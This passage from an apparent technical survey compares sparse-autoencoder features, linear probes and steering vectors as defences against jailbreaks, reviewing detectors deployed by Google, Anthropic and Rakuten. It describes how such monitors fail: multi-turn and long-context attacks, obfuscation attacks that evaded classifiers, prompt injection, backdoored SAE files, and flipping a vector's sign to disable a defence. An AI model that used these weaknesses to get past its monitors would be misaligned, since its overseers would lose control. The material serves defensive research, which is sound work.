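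The linear probe did better and needs no SAE, so someone building a detector can set aside what the experiments reveal about SAEs as a scientific tool, though Marks has a good point about that. Rewording tests by Li and colleagues suggest that the probe may also be more robust.

### Steering with prompts, training and dense vectors

The best-known evidence against SAEs for steering comes from *AxBench*, which tests whether a method can bring a chosen concept into a model's answers. SAE features did worse than prompting, fine-tuning and the best dense steering vectors, which are computed from activations without an SAE. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning.

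The *AxBench* ranking may not carry over to defences, because adding a concept to an answer is a different task from getting a model to refuse. The benchmark is also easier for prompting in particular, since nobody tries to counter the instruction to mention a concept, whereas an attacker can write text that counters a safety instruction in the prompt. Prompting can still be competitive against jailbreaks, as the self-reminder was with CC-Delta on Llama-3.1-8B.

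*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that the benchmark's results understate how well SAEs can steer a model. When the paper's own supervised procedure selected and labelled the features, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA fine-tuning. This suggests that poor feature selection caused much of the original gap. But the procedure needs supervision, as LoRA does, which weakens one reason for using an SAE. Coming close to LoRA also doesn't show that SAE steering performs as well as prompting, which ranked above fine-tuning on the benchmark.

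Jørgensen and Hansen also found signs that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering. If that holds for refusal, a defender could use a less sparse SAE, which captures more of the activation. Evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues suggests that it would also make a better detector.

### Did earlier work steer too few features?

Assogba and colleagues explain the poor results in *AxBench* and in the experiments on Phi-3 Mini by saying that those studies changed only a handful of features and may have relied too heavily on the features' text labels.

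The criticism of labels doesn't fit the Phi-3 Mini experiments well, because O'Brien and colleagues chose their feature by its measured effect on refusals. But it has support as a general warning. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on the prompt in question. One group, for a prompt asking the colour of a sapphire, had three features that all looked as if they might be related to blue. The researchers assembled these groups to study the problem, so the groups don't show how common it is, but a defender choosing among those features by description would have had to guess.

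The claim about the number of features is harder to assess. CC-Delta's vector is a sum of shifts along the chosen features. If their directions are nearly perpendicular and the shifts are of similar size, the vector's length grows with the square root of the number of features. Going from 4 features to 100 then makes the vector about five times as long at the same strength setting. Using more features can therefore look more effective just because the longer vector pushes the model harder.

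Assogba and colleagues varied both the strength and the number of features, so length is probably not the whole explanation. Comparing small and large sets of features at equal length would test this more cleanly.

Their results do support a narrower claim, that an SAE can help to choose a better vector. CC-Delta had a better trade-off not only than CAA but also than LinearAcT, a dense method that rescales and shifts each coordinate of the activations separately at every layer:

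$$a_j \mapsto \omega_j\, a_j + \beta_j .$$

A dense method might still do as well. The finished defence is itself a dense vector, so a better selection procedure could in principle find it without an SAE.

### Shifting a few coordinates

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, describe a selective defence that needs no SAE. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, record the activation at the last token, and compute the first principal component, which is the direction along which these activations vary most. They call it $d_{\text{safe}}$. A mask $m$ then keeps the coordinates with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero:

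$$h' = h + \alpha\,(d_{\text{safe}} \odot m) .$$

This looks much like CC-Delta's formula, but the mask selects coordinates of the activation instead of features. Keeping 5% of them changes about 180 of Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 coordinates. The defence computes the shift in advance, so applying it takes no more compute than adding any other fixed vector.

Shen and colleagues tested nine models on 100 harmful requests with ten kinds of jailbreak. The safety figures in the table are the percentage of attacks blocked, averaged over the ten kinds of jailbreak. The win rate compares the defended model's answers to harmless instructions with the undefended model's, so 50 means no change. For comparison, the table includes SemanticSmoothLLM, a defence that runs the model on several reworded copies of each prompt.

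| Model | Undefended, blocked (%) | SemanticSmoothLLM, blocked (%) / win rate | Jailbreak Antidote, blocked (%) / win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 53.2 | 70.5 / 27.6 | 79.6 / 52.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.3 | 81.9 / 32.7 | 95.5 / 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9 | 88.1 / 31.8 | 99.4 / 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 | 86.6 / 26.6 | 78.0 / 51.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5 | 79.4 / 33.9 | 78.1 / 47.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 61.4 | 83.9 / 34.0 | 100 / 53.5 |
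| Qwen-2-72B | 62.7 | 72.3 / 30.4 | 93.9 / 52.8 |

The published rows for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B are almost identical in every column, which looks like a copying error, so the table leaves both out.

The gains are large, and the win rate stayed near or above 50. However, seven of the ten attacks were well-known templates or simple changes of tense, and the average can be good even if one attack still works well. The win rate is also a poor measure of over-refusal, because it is based on ordinary instructions, which rarely sound dangerous. Shen and colleagues warn that a higher $\alpha$ can make a model refuse more harmless but borderline requests.

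Two of these models also appear in the CC-Delta tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, Jailbreak Antidote blocked 15 percentage points more attacks than the undefended model, while CC-Delta raised the model's safety score by 7 points with lost utility limited to ten points. On Gemma-2-9B, the gains were 24 and 14 points respectively. The attacks, graders and utility measures all differ, so these figures don't show which defence is better, but they give no reason to think that the SAE gives more protection. Testing both methods on the same prompts, including an adaptive attack, would be informative and take little work.

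Simple geometry may explain why so few coordinates are enough, even though the superposition hypothesis says each coordinate takes part in many concepts. Even if the entries of $d_{\text{safe}}$ followed a bell curve, the largest 5% would account for about 28% of its squared length, and a vector keeping only those entries would have a cosine similarity of about 0.53 with the full one. Shen and colleagues found a longer-tailed distribution, in which the largest entries account for more. The masked shift therefore still points largely in the original direction, and a larger $\alpha$ can make up for the lost length.

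Changing fewer coordinates may not by itself protect utility. At the same strength $\alpha$, changing all the coordinates lowered the win rate sharply, but the full vector is longer and so pushes harder. When Shen and colleagues varied the strength on Llama-3.1-8B, changing 5% of the coordinates gave nearly the same trade-off as changing all of them. The choice of coordinates does matter, since changing the largest ones nearly always worked better than changing the same number at random.

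### Using the model's own neurons

The coordinates in Jailbreak Antidote belong to the residual stream. A transformer also has a more natural set of units in its feed-forward blocks, which are the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Such a block computes many intermediate values, called neurons, and adds up one fixed direction for each of them:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j\, u_j ,$$

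where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $u_j$ is its direction (leaving out any constant term). The formula has the same shape as an SAE's decoder, but it is exact. The neurons are part of the model, so they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that neurons' reputation for this is partly undeserved. They found that neurons give as sparse a set of features as an SAE does when researchers trace which internal units produce a given output, and they built a tracing procedure that uses only neurons.

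This is only indirect evidence that neurons could support a detector or a clamp, because it comes from tracing outputs rather than defending a model. A clamp on neurons would also control only what the feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream, while attention could still carry harmful information from earlier tokens. Even so, adding neurons to a comparison takes almost no extra work. Anyone who proposes a new SAE defence should probably run the same feature selection on neurons first, to see whether the SAE adds anything.

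### What an SAE can still offer

An SAE may be most useful when the defender has no labelled examples of the thing that needs changing. Marks gives an example from his own work, in which a classifier wrongly relied on gender. He and his colleagues identified the SAE features related to gender and removed their influence, without a dataset that isolated gender. A defender could try the same on a detector that has learned to recognise the format of a jailbreak instead of its content.

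The evidence for this use has since weakened. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, though he maintains that few other methods could address the general problem. A reader of the exchange asked whether the problem would arise in practice, since a team willing to put effort into interpretability could collect data instead.

Results on removing behaviour with SAE features are also mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one study in which switching off features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data were scarce. In another study they cite, clamping features was less effective than the baselines at removing knowledge about biological weapons. Dangerous knowledge is harder for an SAE to capture than regular expressions, which are a simple, well-defined concept.

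SAEs could also help explain a decision. A linear probe returns only a score, while an SAE detector can also list the features that produced its score. Kantamneni and colleagues used such lists to try to repair classifiers that had failed on unfamiliar inputs. They had a language model rank eight features by relevance and kept only the top-ranked one. AUROC rose by 0.02 and 0.05 on two of the three datasets they tried, much less than the classifiers had lost on the unfamiliar inputs.

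The explanations can also be wrong. One feature separated places in Italy from other places with an AUROC of 0.989, yet its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". That label would have misled someone reviewing a flagged prompt. Another feature predicted fairly well whether a headline dated from the Obama administration, but it fired on strings of numbers. In that case the label was useful, because it showed that the classifier was relying on a spurious pattern in the data.

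The best-supported use of SAEs is finding such accidents. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a detector could have scored well without learning anything about harm. Smith and colleagues corrected this and other differences in format before training their final detectors. The linear probe also benefited from this cleaning, so the SAE contributed to its excellent result.

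Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a well-known grammar dataset. A single feature kept firing on sentences that looked ungrammatical but were labelled grammatical. Three language models classified 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels.

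Logistic regression also picked out many of the same sentences, so an SAE isn't strictly necessary for this work. An SAE is more convenient, though, because public websites already describe many features and give example texts for them. It also separates several patterns that a probe would merge into a single direction.

The SAE can come from a different model than the one being defended. As Smith and colleagues point out, the aim is to find faults in the data, so a team could examine its prompts with the public SAEs for Gemma 2, correct the data, and then train a linear probe on a larger model that has no SAE.

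## What stands between an experiment and a deployed system?

Google, Anthropic and the Japanese internet company Rakuten have all built systems that read a model's activations on live traffic. Only Rakuten's system uses an SAE. The other two use probes, which work on the activations directly. All three detect unwanted content without changing any activations.

### Three working detectors

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. The subject is difficult because harmful requests look much like ordinary security work. The detectors read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on the prompt at a single middle layer. The researchers' selected probe passes each token's activation through a small neural network and averages the results over every window of ten tokens. Its score is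 the highest of these averages. In simplified form, for one of its ten sets of weights,

$$s = \max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j},$$

where $v_j$ measures how harmful token $j$ looks and $a_j$ sets how much that token counts. This work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, but the published error rates come from test collections.

Anthropic's system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. If the probe's smoothed score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score is

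$$s = 0.55\, s_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, s_{\text{classifier}} .$$

Cunningham and colleagues measured the system in December 2025 with a shadow deployment, which records what a system would have done on live traffic without acting on it.

In *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents, so that Rakuten can filter them out before further processing. The system runs Llama 3.1 8B as a "sidecar" next to the model that answers the user. An SAE with 32,768 features encodes the sidecar's activations at layer 12, and a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) uses the resulting feature values to label each token, without the SAE's decoder.

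| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Rakuten and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Probe, no SAE | Linear probe, then a classifier, no SAE | Classifier on SAE features |
| Cost | Under 1/10,000 of a language model used as a classifier | 3.5% of the previous system's compute | 1/10 to 1/500 of language models with similar accuracy |
| Main error figures | Misses 8.6% of short attacks, flags 0.7% of ordinary short prompts | Flags 0.05% of live traffic | F1 score of 96% |

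Prompting the same Llama model to find the personal data gave an F1 score of only 51%. This score combines the share of real items that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

Anthropic's clearest gain is in compute. The previous generation of classifiers reportedly added 23% to the compute needed to run the model, so a system that needs 3.5% as much would add less than 1%. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an earlier two-stage version without a probe. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight target questions. Experts working outside the bounty programme had found such jailbreaks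 for the two-stage version, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

Rakuten's results are the best evidence so far for using SAEs in a deployed detector. The classifiers were trained on synthetic messages because the companies didn't want to train on customers' real data. On real messages, SAE classifiers found more of the personal data than probes on the original activations did. Kantamneni and colleagues found the opposite on most of their tasks. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference, including a larger gap between training and real data, a smaller SAE, and labels for each token instead of each prompt.

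However, a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, matched the SAE classifier when the task was to mark an item's exact boundaries, and did better when marking half the item was enough. In favour of the SAE, Goodfire argues that a company already running a sidecar can add detectors for new subjects at little extra cost. Users have little reason to hide their own address from the detector, so this deployment doesn't show how an SAE would perform against an attacker.

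### When harmful requests are rare

A detector can have low error rates and still be wrong nearly every time it raises a flag. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, which makes about 105 false alarms for each true one. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it flags,

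$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,f}{\pi\, r} .$$

Raising $r$ from 95% to 100% hardly changes the ratio, while halving $f$ halves it.

A second check helps because it runs only on flagged requests, so it can use much more compute on each one. If it catches a share $r_2$ of the harmful requests that reach it and wrongly flags a share $f_2$ of the harmless ones, it multiplies the ratio by $f_2/r_2$. The table applies this to a million requests.

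| Design | Requests given the second check | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector (95%, 1%) | None | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Second check (95%, 1%) | 10,094 | 90 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Weaker second check (95%, 10%) | 10,094 | 90 | 1,000 | 11 |
| Looser detector (99%, 5%), then second check (95%, 1%) | 50,094 | 94 | 500 | 5.3 |

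The third row is probably more realistic than the second. A harmless request that the detector wrongly flags is likely to be hard to classify, so the second check will probably make more mistakes on it than on ordinary traffic. The two stages should therefore rely on different information where possible. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

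Their system resembles the last row. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges. Even so, if 1 in 10,000 exchanges were harmful and the system caught them all, only a fifth of its flags would be correct. The true share of harmful exchanges isn't public.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, so that the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. The error weights, which involve a judgement about base rates, count one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts as heavily as ten points of missed attacks. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, this weighting would treat about 1,000 false alarms as equal to one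 missed attack.

How a system responds to a flagged request matters as much as how many requests it flags. If it flags a harmless request by mistake, blocking leaves the user with no answer, while mild steering might still allow a useful one. This could justify combining an SAE intervention with an imperfect gate, provided the intervention is much gentler than the clamps O'Brien and colleagues used on Phi-3 Mini.

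### Long conversations, other languages and tools

The linear probe that Smith and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but Google DeepMind's production work shows that a similar probe can do badly on other kinds of input. The table gives error rates for a linear probe that averages over all tokens, the selected probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the request.

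| Error (%) | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks disguised by a language model, missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |

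The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the long attacks came from a similar procedure. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of that length makes up about one part in 9,000 of the average, so the linear probe loses it. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but a longer text then has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each of $n$ positions independently has a chance $q$ of passing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is

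$$1 - (1-q)^n .$$

With $q$ at one in a million and $n$ at 900,000, that is about 59%. Neighbouring positions aren't independent, so this overstates the problem, but one of the probes that take the highest score still flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 1.1% of ordinary short ones. Anyone building an SAE detector faces the same choice between averages and maximum values, and most of the SAE experiments used short prompts.

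Training on long prompts also works, but it was 22 times as expensive for Kramár and colleagues. Rakuten's system instead splits text into 128-token sections that overlap by 32 tokens. This works better for detecting an address, which is a few words long, than for detecting a harmful plan that develops over a whole conversation.

Multi-turn attacks start innocently and become harmful over several messages. The selected probe missed a quarter of them, even though its training data included such conversations. A gate that scores only the opening prompt would have even less evidence of an attack, so a deployed gate should compute a new score at every turn.

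The answer can contain evidence that the prompt doesn't. Anthropic's previous system judged prompts and answers separately, and testers got past it with two black-box methods, reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation. Both hide the meaning from a classifier that sees only the prompt or only the answer. Judging each answer together with its prompt roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities, though this comparison is based on 13 vulnerabilities in one system and two in the other.

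Most of the evidence on languages other than English comes from Rakuten. SAE classifiers beat probes on the original activations for Japanese and for mixed text, but not for English alone. The SAE was trained on English and Japanese web text, which may have helped. The Japanese comparison used a different version of Llama and a different SAE, so it doesn't isolate the effect of language. The "living room" feature did not activate in French, which is a reason to test every language a service supports.

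An agent that uses tools also reads text the user didn't write, such as web pages and emails. An attacker can put instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection, and a detector that checks only the user's message will miss them. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example probe that reads the model's activations just before an agent acts and estimates whether the next action follows an injected instruction. The main results from Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't include a separate error rate for tool use.

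### Thresholds that stop fitting

A threshold that gives the right number of flags on one collection of text may not do so on another. Cunningham and colleagues set one classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and it flagged only 0.038% of live traffic. Without labelled attacks from the same traffic, an operator can't tell whether the classifier also misses more attacks there.

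Traffic changes with new users and products, and the model changes too. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning often makes an existing probe unreliable, although the information it needs usually remains in the activations. An operator can watch the daily flag rate for sudden changes, but this won't reveal a detector that flags the wrong requests at the usual rate. Regular tests on labelled examples can reveal this failure. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of live traffic would need about a million requests to contain 100 harmful ones, so testers have to supply most of the harmful examples.

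### Reading activations on a busy server

Experiments usually run on research software that lets the user stop at any layer and inspect the activations. Production servers are much less flexible because they are optimised for speed. Ko and colleagues built their plug-in because vLLM, a popular open-source server, doesn't by itself let operators read or change the internal states that such methods need.

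Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026) explains why adding this access is difficult. To keep its GPUs busy, a server joins tokens from many requests into one long list, so a detector must track which token belongs to which user. The server also splits long prompts into chunks, so each prompt's activations arrive in several pieces. A large model runs across several GPUs, each of which may hold only part of an activation at a given moment. Many servers also use CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the server replays for each new token. This leaves little room for code that changes the operations partway through a replay.

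A gated shift can work within that last restriction. Instead of deciding whether to run the intervention, the server always computes

$$h' = h + g\,v,$$

with a separate value of $g$ for each request. The operations are the same whether $g$ is 0 or 1, so the server can record them once. A gated clamp can use the same trick. Stored results need attention too, because servers often reuse earlier computations when several requests begin with the same text. If the server doesn't also store the detector's scores for that text, the detector will miss it.

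Even finding the right activation can be awkward. vLLM keeps the residual stream in two parts that it later adds together, so the steering code in *VERS* (2026), a method for steering reasoning models, has to edit their sum. A defence attached to only one part would give the SAE inputs unlike those it was trained on. The server would probably keep running without an error, so operators should regularly run test prompts with known feature values through the live system.

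This engineering overhead can exceed that of the detector's own arithmetic. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that copies activations from the GPU to main memory while the server runs. The tool slowed batch processing by 0.4% to 6.8% and added about 6% overhead in moderately busy online use. By comparison, the arithmetic for a detector with 100 JumpReLU features takes about 0.004% of Gemma-2-9B's compute. Computing the score on the GPU should avoid most of the copying, because the server then sends out one number per token instead of 3,584.

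### Has anyone deployed an SAE intervention?

As of late 2026, no public account seems to describe an SAE-based intervention protecting a production service, though a company could be running one without saying so.

The closest case to a deployed defence is Ember, a hosted API for reading and steering SAE features, which Goodfire released in December 2024 with support for two Llama models. Goodfire used it to demonstrate a defence that detects a jailbreak pattern and then raises a refusal feature. The company reported that this made the model much more resistant to prompts from the StrongREJECT collection, with no effect on performance, latency or cost. However, the test didn't include attacks adapted to the defence, and providing a steering tool is different from relying on it to protect users.

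Model size doesn't seem to be the main barrier. Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Ten groups of eight GPUs, with each group processing 14,000 tokens per second, could do this in about six hours. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the activations and demonstrated steering while the model was reasoning.

Testing may be a bigger barrier. A company can run a detector on live traffic for a month without affecting any user, as Anthropic did. In such a trial, a steered model has to write a second answer to every request, and someone then has to judge whether that answer is worse. Running the trial on a small sample of ordinary traffic would cost less, but the sample would contain very few attacks.

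### Who can use the defence, and who can remove it

Whoever runs a model can read and change its activations. This includes a developer serving its own model, a cloud company hosting an open one, and a business running an open model on its own machines. A customer who uses a closed model through an ordinary interface can only send and receive text.

That customer can still use a sidecar, as Rakuten did, because a sidecar needs only the text. But the customer then has to run a second model, and that model's activations may not show what the answering model is about to do. A sidecar also can't steer the answering model, so a customer without access to the answering model's activations can detect a problem and block a request but can't clamp a feature.

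Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the SAE. A developer could build a fixed shift into the released model by storing $v$ as an extra constant in one layer, but a user could subtract it. The defence is therefore reliable only while the developer hosts the model and keeps the weights private. A model trained to refuse has no separate part to switch off, though people with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away too.

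### Securing the SAE file

*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tampered SAE can add hidden behaviour to an unchanged language model while several standard measures of SAE quality change little.

An operator should therefore treat the SAE as part of the software that controls the model. The operator should record who trained it, on which data, for which model and layer, and where the file was obtained. Each time the server starts, it can check that the file matches the approved version by using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. A digital signature also confirms that the file came from the holder of a particular key. Neither check helps if the file was already malicious when the publisher signed it, so the operator also has to test the behaviour of the whole system. Those tests may miss behaviour that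 appears only under rare conditions, so it is worth paying for an SAE from a trusted source or training one in-house.

The damage a tampered decoder can do depends on the design of the defence. SAE insertion passes the decoder's entire output to the model, so any change to the decoder reaches the later layers. A clamp that keeps the reconstruction error uses only the decoder directions of the chosen features, which an operator can inspect and test. A detector doesn't use the decoder, but an attacker who tampered with the encoder could make it miss subjects of their choice. A fixed shift needs only the finished vector $v$, which is the same for every input and so can't contain a hidden trigger of its own.

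The defence's settings need the same protection as the SAE. Reversing the sign of $v$ would steer the model away from refusal instead of towards it, and raising a gate's threshold far enough would switch the defence off. Both changes are tiny and leave the SAE file untouched, so the hash and signature should also cover the feature list, vector, strength and thresholds. The operator should decide in advance whether the service stops or continues without the defence if a check fails.
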